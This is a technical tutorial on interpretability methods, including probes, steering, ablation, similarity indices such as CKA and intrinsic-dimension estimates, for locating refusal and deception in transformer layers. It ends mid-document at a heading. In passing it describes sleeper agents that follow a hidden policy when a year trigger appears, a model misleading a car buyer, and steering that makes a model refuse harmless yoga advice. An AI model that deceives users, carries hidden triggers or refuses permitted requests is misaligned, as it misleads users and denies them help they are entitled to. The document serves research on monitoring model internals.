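# Using the geometry of each layer to locate refusal and deception in neural networks

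## What it means to locate a behaviour in a layer

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of numerical steps called layers. Training sets the numbers that govern each step (the weights), so a developer cannot read the code to find the part that makes a chatbot refuse a dangerous request. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, instead run the network on many inputs, record the vector of numbers that each layer produces, and check at which layer something relevant to the behaviour appears. They often report results such as "refusal is located at layer 15".

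The depth matters in practice because a monitor that checks a network's internal vectors for signs of deception has to check some layer, and an intervention that changes those vectors has to act on one. But the claim about layer 15 can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the other two.

### The layers of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, its embedding. Every layer then updates these vectors. Write $h_\ell$ for the vectors after layer $\ell$, and $h_0$ for the embeddings. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the update for one layer as

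$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

$\mathrm{Attn}$ is the attention step, which moves information between token positions. $\mathrm{MLP}$ (multi-layer perceptron) is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. The formula omits the rescaling that real models also apply to the vectors.

For the question of location, the plus signs matter most. A layer adds to its input and does not replace it, which is why, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains, people call the running vector the residual stream. Much of the literature takes this view of the transformer from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Unrolling the update gives

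$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right).$$

So the vector at layer 15 is the embedding plus thirty separate additions, and only two of the thirty come from layer 15.

An activation is the vector that a network holds at a given layer for a given input. A prompt of fifty tokens has fifty activations per layer, one for each token, and studies of refusal usually keep the one at the final token. In a chat model, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the final position can draw on the whole prompt. The model also computes the first token of its answer from that position. Chat software adds a few marker tokens after the request, so the final token is rarely the user's last word. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) concentrates on these added tokens because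 the model forms its response there.

The same layer number can mean different depths in different models. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Llama-3.3-70B has 80, so layer 15 is near the middle of the smaller model but less than a fifth of the way through the larger. Relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers, makes the two comparable. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) provides some evidence for this correction. It trained linear maps from every layer of a shallow Qwen model to every layer of a deeper, separately trained one, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. Numbering can also differ by one within the same model, because Arditi and colleagues record the vector at the start of a layer and Barez and colleagues record it at the end.

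### Refusal and deception as behaviours

*Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) defines refusal as an explicit rejection caused by the harmful or unethical implications of a request. For example, when Arditi and colleagues asked Llama-3 8B Instruct for a defamatory article about a US president's supposed drug addiction, the model replied that it could not write defamatory content and offered other help. Refusal is fairly easy to score. Arditi and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and use a separate classifier to check whether the text is harmful. Models also refuse harmless requests, so whether a request is harmful is a separate fact from whether the model will refuse it.

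Deception is harder to define. A workable definition is an output that would give the user a false belief even though the model has information to the contrary. Suppose a model is playing a car seller, its instructions include the fact that the gearbox is faulty, and it tells the buyer that the gearbox is sound. Without the line about the fault, the same sentence would be an honest error. A reader therefore cannot tell from the words alone whether the answer was deceptive, which is a large part of the reason for looking at activations. Barez and colleagues discuss a related case, the sleeper agent, which behaves normally when the year in the prompt is 2023 and follows a hidden dangerous policy when it is 2024. This behaviour is concealed but need not involve a false statement.

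### From prompts to a table of numbers

When a model processes $N$ prompts, each layer $\ell$ outputs a $d$-dimensional activation vector at the final token of each prompt. Stacking these vectors as rows gives an $N \times d$ matrix $X_\ell$. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the general case, in which measuring a system's responses to $n$ stimuli gives an $n \times p$ matrix. This covers recordings from a monkey's visual cortex as well as neural networks.

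Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute their directions. For Llama-3 8B, which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, one token position gives each layer a table of 256 by 4,096, or about a million numbers.

Each row number refers to the same prompt in every table, so a similarity index can compare two layers by measuring how similarly they arrange the prompts. The rows of a single table form a cloud of points, and intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe that cloud locally. If each row is labelled, for example as harmful or harmless, linear separability measures how well a flat boundary divides the two classes. None of these measurements requires changing the model or having it generate an answer. The tables omit the other token positions, the weights, and everything that happens after the answer begins.

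### Three meanings of "located at layer 15"

The most modest meaning is that the information can be read there. The standard instrument is a linear probe, a linear classifier that researchers train on the rows of $X_{15}$ to predict the label:

$$p(\text{harmful} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe predicts the labels of prompts outside its training set, the information is decodable at that layer. The condition matters, because a flat boundary can split 256 points in 4,096 dimensions in almost any way one likes, so a perfect score on the training prompts means nothing. A simpler instrument is the difference-in-means direction, the vector from the average activation of one class to that of the other:

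$$r_\ell = \mathrm{mean}(h_\ell \mid \text{class A}) - \mathrm{mean}(h_\ell \mid \text{class B}).$$

The product $r_\ell^\top h_\ell$ then gives each prompt a score along that direction.

In a stronger sense, a behaviour is located in layer 15 if changing the activations there changes what the model does. Steering adds a vector $v$ to a layer's activations while the model runs, $\tilde h_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and $v$ is often a difference-in-means direction. When Arditi and colleagues added a refusal direction to the activations of Gemma 7B IT, the model declined to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

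Ablation removes something in order to see what depends on it. For a direction $w$, this means subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w.$$

One can also ablate a whole layer, as Csordás and colleagues did, by passing its input on unchanged.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe activation patching as overwriting activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, gives an example in which a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again but, at one layer and one position, inserts the activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation carried the information that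 distinguishes the two cases; otherwise, the information was elsewhere.

Ablation and steering can also mislead. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may behave as before after an ablation because it holds a redundant copy of the information, and that steering can work through a pathway that has little to do with how the model normally produces the behaviour. Still, these methods test influence, which a probe does not. Information can be most readable in a much earlier layer than the one where changing it starts to matter. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) found an attribute most readable at layer 8 of 80, but changing it had almost no effect on a late-layer readout until around layer 36.

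Finally, "located at layer 15" can mean that safety training changed the weights of layer 15 in a way that matters for refusal. Safety training is further training (fine-tuning) that takes a base model, which only predicts text, and makes it refuse reliably. Zong and colleagues tested this by copying weights from safety-trained models into matching base models. They tested one pair on thirty harmful prompts that the base model had answered. Copying all the MLP weights made the base model refuse 19 of them, and copying all the attention weights made it refuse 5. They then added MLP weights in blocks of four layers, choosing at each step the block that restored the most refusal. Layers 8 to 11 were chosen first in all six searches, across models of 28 and 32 layers.

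The layers whose weights changed may not be the layers that compute refusal, so neither can be safely inferred from the other. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a component can look decisive in its activations because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier components, while the training that produced the capability changed weights earlier in the network. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports working refusal circuits (sets of connected components that produce refusals) in base models, before any safety training. In Llama-3-8B, the circuit drifted during that training, to a similarity of about 0.60 with the original after several steps. Safety training may partly be adjusting existing circuits, in which case the weights it changes need not be where the model computes refusal.

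### Why the residual stream blurs location

Whatever layer 10 writes is still in the sum at layers 11, 12 and 15, unless a later layer cancels it. A probe that succeeds at layer 15 may therefore be detecting what layer 10 wrote. As Okamoto and Sarti put it, a feature stays readable downstream "even when nothing later consumes it". Henry (2026) concludes in *The Concept Allocation Zone* that the common practice of reporting a single best layer shows where a concept is easiest to read, but not how it got there.

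The amount of leftover information can be very large. *What do your logits know?* (2026) used probes on the residual stream of models that answer questions about pictures, and recovered nearly every attribute of the scene with near-perfect accuracy, including background objects that the question did not concern. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) shows how this makes localisation harder. In Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images, a probe on the full activation distinguished two kinds of task at every depth, apparently from their vocabulary. A probe along a single direction helped more, but only narrowed the search to layers 0 to 15. Intervening along that direction had its largest effect at layer 5, which did not stand out in the probe's scores.

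The stream does change with depth, though. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tracks the directions of mathematical concepts through several models. The cosine between a concept's directions at adjacent layers (1 would mean no change) is 0.88 to 0.90, and the similarity decays over about 10 or 11 layers. Pseudo-concepts, used as controls, drifted just as much, so the drift is a property of the stream rather than of any particular concept. A direction from layer 15 is slightly off at layer 16 and a poor match by layer 26. The pattern of similarities among the concepts hardly changes, with agreement of 0.98 to 0.99 between layers, although shared sampling noise may inflate that figure. Two layers could therefore look almost identical on a measure that compares only how they arrange their inputs, even though every direction one might steer along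 has turned.

Layers also differ in how they change the stream. In Llama 3.1 70B, on ten school mathematics problems, Csordás and colleagues found that most layers in the first half tend to erase parts of the stream, while layers after the midpoint strengthen what is already in it. Each layer's contribution also shrinks sharply relative to the stream around the middle and recovers only in the last few layers. Because these contributions are small, neighbouring tables in the second half are hard to tell apart.

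### Can shape alone find the layer?

Researchers mostly choose a layer by trying all of them. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) describes the usual rule of thumb, that middle layers are richest in information, and the usual remedy when that is not good enough, which is to train a probe for every layer and often for every token position. For steering, the search takes more computation because researchers must test how each candidate affects the model's output. Arditi and colleagues chose their refusal direction this way.

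The best result of such a search may also be fragile, meaning that a small change in layer, strength, prompt or later training removes or reverses its effect. Barez and colleagues warn that a steering direction from one model, task or set of prompts may fail on another. Something similar happens with weights. In five of the six searches by Zong and colleagues, adding more blocks from the safety-trained model reduced refusal at some point.

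Measuring the similarity, dimension or separability of the tables $X_\ell$ cannot by itself prove how later layers use them. The activations at layer 15 depend on the embeddings and the weights of layers 1 to 15, but not on any later layer. Replacing every later layer would therefore leave $X_{15}$ unchanged, though the model's behaviour might change completely. Geometry can still be a reliable guide if training tends to produce networks in which a certain geometry goes along with a certain use. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens regularly enough to pick the layer from the tables alone, which would be much easier than intervening on the network.

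## How alike two layers are, measured by similarity indices

A similarity index gives each pair of layers in a model a number for how similarly they arrange a set of prompts. If the prompts are a mix of dangerous and harmless requests, and layers 8 to 14 arrange them in almost the same way but layer 15 arranges them differently, the change at layer 15 might be related to refusal.

Comparing the two tables column by column will not give that number, because each column holds the values of one neuron (one coordinate of the activation), and networks spread each feature over many neurons, as Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues point out in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021). Neuron 17 of one layer need not correspond to neuron 17 of another, or to any other single neuron. In separately trained networks, the order of the neurons is also arbitrary, and the layers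 may differ in width. The residual stream is a partial exception because every layer adds to the same coordinates, but the direction for a concept still gradually changes with depth.

The rows do correspond, so the usual indices compare how the two layers arrange the prompts.

### Building CKA from two tables

The most common index is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues brought to the comparison of neural networks in 2019. Take a table $X$ with $n$ prompts and $p$ neurons, and a table $Y$ with the same prompts and $q$ neurons. First subtract from each column its mean, so that any offset common to all prompts drops out. Then form the Gram matrices

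$$K = XX^\top, \qquad L = YY^\top.$$

Both are $n \times n$, whatever the widths of the layers. The entry $K_{ij}$ is the dot product of the activations for prompts $i$ and $j$, so it is large and positive when the layer moves both prompts away from the average in the same direction. Finally, multiply the two matrices entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the sizes of the matrices:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

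This is the cosine of the angle between the two Gram matrices, each treated as one long vector, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Papers usually write the numerator as the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is the same sum divided by $(n-1)^2$. Computing the score for every pair of layers gives a square map with layer depth on both axes, where a run of similar layers appears as a bright block on the diagonal.

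Rotating the cloud of activations leaves CKA unchanged. A rotation replaces $X$ by $XQ$, where $QQ^\top$ is the identity, so $K$ becomes $XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top$, its original value. Multiplying all activations by a constant also leaves CKA unchanged, because the constant cancels in the division. Stretching the cloud along one axis does change the score. CKA can compare separately trained networks because rotation does not affect it. For the same reason, a CKA of 1 between two layers does not guarantee that a steering vector from one will work in the other.

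CKA also weights what it compares. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, write it in terms of principal components, the directions along which a cloud varies most, second most, and so on:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda^X_i \lambda^Y_j \,\langle u^X_i, u^Y_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda^X_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda^Y_j)^2}}.$$

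Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along component $i$, and $u_i$ lists the prompts' scores on that component, scaled to length one. If a component has a hundredth of another's variance, it has a hundredth of the weight in each product. If one component in each layer holds nearly all of that layer's variance, CKA is approximately the squared cosine between those two components, and the other components barely affect it.

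### SVCCA and nearest-neighbour overlap

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) is an older index that weights directions differently. It first keeps only the strongest directions of each table. Canonical correlation analysis then finds pairs of directions, one from each layer, along which the prompts' scores correlate as strongly as possible, and the index averages those correlations. Every kept direction counts equally, and stretching the kept directions unevenly doesn't change the index. The first step is necessary because, with 256 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, almost any two tables have directions that correlate perfectly.

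Nearest-neighbour overlap discards nearly all the distances. For each prompt $i$, list the $k$ prompts closest to it in one layer, $N^X_k(i)$, and in the other, $N^Y_k(i)$. The index is the average share that the lists have in common:

$$s_N = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| N^X_k(i) \cap N^Y_k(i) \right|.$$

For unrelated layers, the average fraction of a prompt's $k$ nearest neighbours that both layers share is about $k/(n-1)$, or 0.04 for ten neighbours among 256 prompts. This fraction shows whether small neighbourhoods survive from layer to layer, but it does not measure how far apart the neighbourhoods are.

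Different similarity indices sometimes give much the same result. Kapil and Upla (2026), in *TGO-II*, trained a small vision transformer and computed both CKA and SVCCA on 1,000 images. Both indices fell during training, and at the end layers 4 and 5 were the least similar pair of neighbouring layers by both. In general, though, even versions of CKA agree poorly with each other. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, needed 12 names to cover the variants of CKA in five code packages. The variants gave widely different scores on the same data, and no simple change of scale converted one into another. A CKA score of 0.8 therefore means little without knowing which estimator was used.

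### The maps of vision transformers and ResNets

The best-known similarity maps date from 2021, when Raghu and colleagues compared two kinds of image classifier, ResNets and vision transformers. ResNets are convolutional networks, which combine information from small areas of the image in early layers and from larger areas in later ones. Vision transformers cut the image into patches, treat them as tokens, and can relate distant patches from the first layer.

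The ResNets' similarity maps showed separate lower and higher stages, while the vision transformers' maps were fairly uniform, with much similarity even between low and high layers. When Raghu and colleagues compared the two kinds of network directly, the lower half of the ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer's, and the upper half resembled the next third. The last third of the transformer had no close counterpart in the ResNet. The same relative depth can therefore correspond to quite different stages of processing in two architectures.

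They then tested where the uniformity comes from. A vision transformer has a residual stream like a language model's, because skip connections carry each layer's input past the computation and add it back in. Raghu and colleagues trained transformers without the skip connections in one block, and the map split in two at that block, with very little similarity between the layers before it and after it. Much of the likeness between distant layers is therefore simply old content that the stream carries forward. (For a block in the middle of the network, the change cost 4% in performance, so the split in the map was far more dramatic than the loss of function.)

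*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) found large blocks of near-identical layers in very wide or deep ResNets, and showed that the layers in such a block share one dominant principal component. Nguyen and colleagues later traced that component to a small group of images that produced far larger activations than the rest. These images had blue backgrounds in one training run and white backgrounds in another run of the same architecture. Leaving out the 10% most dominant images removed the block in all three runs they examined, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough.

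### Maps of recent language models

Language models have a residual stream, so their similarity maps should also be smooth. Recent work finds some structure in them, usually three phases. *CAST* (2025) reports early, middle and late groups of transformer layers with clear boundaries, using a version of CKA that replaces the dot product with a measure that falls off with distance. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (Usama and Jung, 2026) computes full maps for thirteen models with 1.6 to 14 billion parameters and describes the same three phases. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, its grouping algorithm put layers 0 to 2 in the same group as layers 19 to 27, despite the many layers between them. If this grouping is right, the model rearranges its inputs in the middle layers and then partly restores the earlier arrangement.

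In Qwen2.5-7B, layers that are further apart are less similar. Of the 27 pairs of adjacent layers, 26 (96%) have a CKA of at least 0.8, compared with 125 of the 351 non-adjacent pairs (36%). Usama and Jung stress that 4.8 times as many non-adjacent pairs as adjacent pairs reach 0.8, but a model with 28 layers has 13 times as many non-adjacent pairs in total. The share of non-adjacent pairs that reach 0.8 also varies widely between models. It is 93% in SmolLM3-3B, which makes that model close to a single block, but only 19% in Qwen3-4B.

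*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) applies CKA to the directions that represent vocabulary items at each layer, rather than to prompts, and combines the resulting maps with four other diagnostics. It places the middle regime at layers 6 to 37 of 40 in Qwen3-14B, and at different depths in other models. Because the curves for the Qwen models fluctuate locally, the paper bases the boundaries on sustained trends rather than single dips. In Qwen3-14B the middle regime covers more than three quarters of the network, so it is a poor guide to which middle layers to search for refusal.

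### High scores for unrelated activations

Ordinary CKA has a serious statistical flaw when there are fewer prompts than neurons, which is the normal situation with language models. It can be close to 1 for two tables of random numbers that have nothing to do with each other. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for this case which, for more than a few prompts, amounts to

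$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{unrelated}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+n/p)(1+n/q)}}.$$

With 500 prompts and two layers of 4,096 neurons, $n/p$ is 0.122, and the score is $1/1.122$, or about 0.89. With 10,000 prompts, $n/p$ is 2.44 and the score falls to 0.29. The 256 prompts that Arditi and colleagues used to find refusal directions would give a score of 0.94.

The cause is the diagonal of the Gram matrices. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the off-diagonal entries of $K$ and $L$ are small. The diagonal entries are large in both matrices, which raises CKA even though these entries only compare each prompt with itself.

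The remedy is to leave the diagonal out. Set the diagonals of $K$ and $L$ to zero, let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the sums of row $i$ in the two matrices, and let $A$ and $B$ be the totals of all their entries. The debiased estimator of HSIC is then

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\sum_{i \neq j} K_{ij}L_{ij} - \frac{2}{n-2}\sum_i a_i b_i + \frac{AB}{(n-1)(n-2)}\right].$$

The first term is the earlier sum of products without the diagonal, and the other two terms do the centring. Using this estimator in both the numerator and the denominator gives debiased CKA, which can fall slightly below zero. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests both versions on unrelated random data with 200 samples and 8,192 dimensions. Ordinary CKA was 0.976, exactly as the formula predicts, and debiased CKA was 0.001.

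This bias probably matters less for real activations than the random example suggests, because real activations do not spread evenly over all their dimensions. In the formula, $p$ and $q$ then shrink to the number of directions that effectively carry the variance. Usama and Jung used the ordinary formula on 512 text samples, and Qwen2.5-7B is 3,584 dimensions wide. Unrelated activations would score 0.875 if they filled the whole width, which is above the 0.8 threshold, but only 0.09 if they effectively filled 50 directions. Tang and colleagues compared unrelated language models at layer 18 with 200 prompts, and debiasing lowered the average score from 0.718 to 0.646, so the distortion is real but moderate. It can also vary with depth, which is a more awkward problem for maps. Scores are inflated more for layers whose activations spread over more directions, so ordinary CKA could show these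 layers as a block for reasons unrelated to shared content.

A shuffled-row control checks for this without any formula. It involves shuffling the rows of one table, so that prompt 1 in the first layer lines up with, say, prompt 207 in the second, and computing the score again. Shuffling keeps the shape of each cloud and removes only the correspondence between prompts, so the remaining score is the floor. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports a CKA of 0.79 between layers 5 and 11 of the part of a robot-control model that generates actions. After shuffling, the CKA was 0.02, so almost none of the 0.79 comes from the shapes of the clouds alone.

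Some comparisons fail this control. Murphy and colleagues compared image classifiers with recordings of human brain activity. On the magnetoencephalography recordings, ordinary CKA was the same with or without shuffling the data, so the apparent agreement between network and brain was entirely spurious. Debiased CKA was zero on the shuffled data and showed no agreement on the unshuffled data either. *MiniWAM* (2026) states that, in its own comparisons, a score no higher than the random-pair control is not evidence of learned alignment.

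### Sample size and stretched distances

Debiasing does not make the estimate perfect. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator at all. One can estimate its numerator and the parts of its denominator without bias, but the ratio brings some bias back. They propose dropping the division and measuring a distance. Write $\bar k(u,u')$ for the centred similarity of inputs $u$ and $u'$ in one layer, and $\bar h(u,u')$ for the same quantity in the other. The squared centered kernel distance is

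$$\mathrm{CKD}^2 = \mathbb{E}_{u,u'}\left[\left(\bar k(u,u') - \bar h(u,u')\right)^2\right],$$

the average squared disagreement over pairs of inputs. This does have an unbiased estimator. Its error shrinks in proportion to $1/M + 1/N$, where $M$ is the number of inputs and $N$ the number of recorded neurons, and the rate does not worsen as the inputs become more complex. That is good news for language models, since it means that a few thousand prompts can suffice even though the space of possible prompts is enormous. The price is that CKD, unlike CKA, changes when one layer's activations are uniformly larger, so layers of very different scale need rescaling first.

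Sample size also affects the scale at which neighbour overlap compares layers. With $k$ fixed at 10, a larger set of prompts brings the tenth neighbour closer, which makes the comparison finer. Two studies with the same $k$ but different numbers of prompts therefore compare layers at different scales. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that this explains at least part of an earlier finding that the overlap between models collapses on larger test sets. In their experiments with vision and language models, the overlap stayed nearly stable when $k$ grew in proportion to the number of inputs, at least for some kinds of features.

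Shi and colleagues also point out that CKA depends on the sizes of distances and not just on their order. Stretching some distances more than others can therefore lower CKA even if their ranking, and so every list of neighbours, stays the same. Suppose four prompts form two pairs, one about weapons and one about cooking. In one layer, prompts within a pair lie 9 units apart and prompts from different pairs lie 10 units apart. In a later layer, these distances are 1 and 10. Each prompt has the same nearest neighbour in both layers, so the overlap for $k=1$ is perfect, but CKA is 0.73. A layer that only sharpens an existing distinction can thus produce a visible drop in the map.

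Whether that drop is a defect depends on the purpose. An index based on order is better for finding the layer where a distinction first appears, but it discards the size of the distinction, which is needed to find the layer where it becomes large enough to act on. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index of this kind. It takes three prompts A, B and C at a time and checks whether both layers agree that A is closer to B than to C. The score is the share of triplets on which the layers agree, and it is about 0.5 for unrelated layers, whatever the number of prompts or neurons. If 1% of the prompts are outliers, they can shift the score by at most about 0.03, whereas removing 1% of the images erased a whole block from one of the ResNet maps.

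### Similar activations, different reasoning

Whether similar activations imply similar behaviour is a separate question from whether the score measures similarity correctly. The best evidence on it comes from comparing models with one another. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 14 language models, with two larger models as a check on scale. They computed CKA between the models' activations at the last token of each problem.

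Models had more similar activations on problems that most of them failed (average CKA 0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830), although mathematics showed the opposite pattern. Pairs of models that gave different answers were also more alike (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906). Both results suggest that similar activations do not mean similar reasoning. Usama and Chang then split each model at the layer where a probe could first predict whether its answer would be correct. The average similarity between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode a problem in similar ways but then process it differently.

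They also tested whether the information that the models share affects their answers. A probe trained to predict correctness on one model was right 66% of the time on another, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the directions that the probe relied on, only 1.5% of answers changed, or 5.5% in a version of the test with more problems. The gap between information that can be decoded and information that a model uses to produce its answers therefore also appears across models.

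The exact numbers are somewhat doubtful, because the paper uses ordinary CKA on groups of only 201 hard and 224 easy problems. The difference in group size would shift the score of unrelated data by less than 0.03, so it cannot by itself explain the gap between hard and easy problems. A larger problem is that the paper also reports a similarity of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 after the decision. It also reports that untrained models are more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), whereas Tang and colleagues, using debiased CKA, found that trained models are more alike (about 0.69) than untrained ones (about 0.46). The ordinary formula's bias may well explain this conflict, since it inflates scores most where activations spread over many directions.

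Tang and colleagues found debiased similarity scores between 0.61 and 0.80 for every pair of seven unrelated models. One small Qwen model was slightly more similar to an unrelated model than to its own chat version. A high score is evidence that two sets of activations arrange the inputs alike, but only weak evidence about any later computation.

### Locating a behaviour from a block boundary

When a similarity index weights directions by their variance, a map of layer similarities could miss the layer where refusal arises or mark the wrong one.

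Suppose layer 14 spreads its variance evenly over 99 directions. Layer 15 keeps them all and adds one that perfectly separates the requests the model will refuse from those it will answer. If the new direction holds 1% of the variance at layer 15, the CKA between the two layers is 0.995. Nobody would draw a boundary between layers that similar, even though the new direction is the most important change in the network for locating refusal. If the new direction holds 10% of the variance, CKA drops to 0.67, and at 30% it drops to 0.23. A CKA map therefore reveals a behaviour only when that behaviour dominates the differences between prompts. Skipping the layers inside a block of high similarity is no safer, since *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* found that each of them still computes a nonlinear transformation of its input.

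A boundary on the map may have nothing to do with refusal. In the ResNets, background colour was enough to produce one. For text, the equivalent might be prompt length, language, or a few prompts with unusually large activations. An easy check is to remove the prompts with the largest activations and redraw the map. If the boundary disappears, those prompts caused it.

The choice of prompts gives the researcher some control over what the index measures. Usama and Jung drew their samples from ordinary web text, which contains few requests that a model would refuse, so refusal can contribute little to their maps. In a set that is half harmful and half harmless, with the halves matched for topic and length, the difference between them could account for a large share of the variance. *MiniWAM* also subtracts whatever a linear model can predict from known nuisance variables before computing CKA,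 but cautions that this removes only what such a model can capture. Comparing scores on harmful prompts with scores on harmless ones also makes the index more specific, which is useful for measuring the effects of fine-tuning.

Even with debiased scores, a low shuffled control and well-matched prompts, a boundary at layer 15 means only that the model's arrangement of those prompts changes there. That is a reason to train a probe at layers 14 and 15, or to intervene at both, but it doesn't show which feature changed, whether later layers use it, or which direction to steer in. If the map is smooth, refusal could still arise at a particular layer, because a decision that occupies one direction out of a hundred would leave the map just as smooth.

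## How many dimensions the activations occupy at each depth

Each activation in Llama-3 8B has 4,096 coordinates, but the activations for real text have a far lower intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent ways they vary. A sheet of paper rolled into a scroll sits in three-dimensional space but has an intrinsic dimension of 2, because two numbers specify any position on the sheet. Estimates for language models are usually in the tens or lower.

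In many published measurements, the intrinsic dimension of the activations peaks somewhere in the middle layers of the network. If those layers process the meaning of a text, they might also be a sensible place to look for refusal.

### The two-nearest-neighbour estimate

The most common estimator, TwoNN, dates from 2017 and uses only two distances per point: $r_1$ to its nearest neighbour and $r_2$ to its second nearest. It relies on how quickly volume grows with radius. In $d$ dimensions, the volume of a ball of radius $r$ is proportional to $r^d$. Suppose that the points around a given prompt have uniform density out to the second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius $r_2$, and the chance that it lies within the smaller radius $r_2/\mu$ is the ratio of the two volumes:

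$$P\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > \mu\right) = \frac{(r_2/\mu)^d}{r_2^{\,d}} = \mu^{-d}.$$

The ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ therefore has density $d\,\mu^{-(d+1)}$. For $N$ prompts with independent ratios $\mu_i$, the log-likelihood is $N\ln d - (d+1)\sum_i \ln\mu_i$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln(r_{i,2}/r_{i,1})}.$$

For example, if five prompts have ratios of second- to first-neighbour distance of 1.05, 1.10, 1.20, 1.02 and 1.08, the logarithms are 0.0488, 0.0953, 0.1823, 0.0198 and 0.0770. These sum to 0.4232, so the estimated dimension is $5/0.4232$, or about 11.8. Ratios close to 1 indicate a high dimension, because volume grows so steeply with radius that a slightly larger radius reaches the next point. In two dimensions, the second neighbour would typically be about 65% further away than the first.

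Five prompts are far too few. The relative error is roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 45% here, and dropping the prompt with the ratio of 1.20 raises the estimate to 16.6. The error falls to about 6% with 256 prompts and about 1% with 10,000, if the assumption of uniform density holds.

### Choosing a scale

That assumption can fail in both very small and large neighbourhoods. Very close to a point, noise dominates the distances and inflates the estimate because it spreads in every direction. In larger neighbourhoods, the density varies and the cloud of points curves. *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Yin, Srinivasa and Chang, 2024) tested several estimators on 1,000 artificial points from a 10-dimensional sphere inside a 4,096-dimensional space. TwoNN gave an estimate of 8.8 dimensions without added noise and 14.0 with it.

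GRIDE, the generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator, lets the researcher move away from the noisy end. It uses the distances to neighbours $k$ and $2k$ instead of neighbours 1 and 2. Under the same assumption of uniform density, now out to neighbour $2k$, their ratio has density

$$f(\mu) = \frac{d}{B(k,k)}\,\left(1-\mu^{-d}\right)^{k-1}\mu^{-(kd+1)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. For $k=1$ this is the TwoNN density again. For larger $k$ there is no simple formula for $\hat d$, so a computer searches for the value that makes the observed ratios most likely. Researchers repeat the search for $k = 1, 2, 4, 8$ and so on, and choose a $k$ from a range where the estimate hardly changes. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, usually settled on a $k$ near 32 for sets of 10,000 texts, and halving or doubling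 it barely altered their profiles.

Studies of refusal often use too few prompts for a large $k$. In a set of 256 prompts, like that of Arditi and colleagues, the estimate at $k=32$ uses the 64th neighbour, which takes in a quarter of the set and is no longer local. These studies are left with a small $k$, where the estimate is most sensitive to noise.

### Linear counts of dimension

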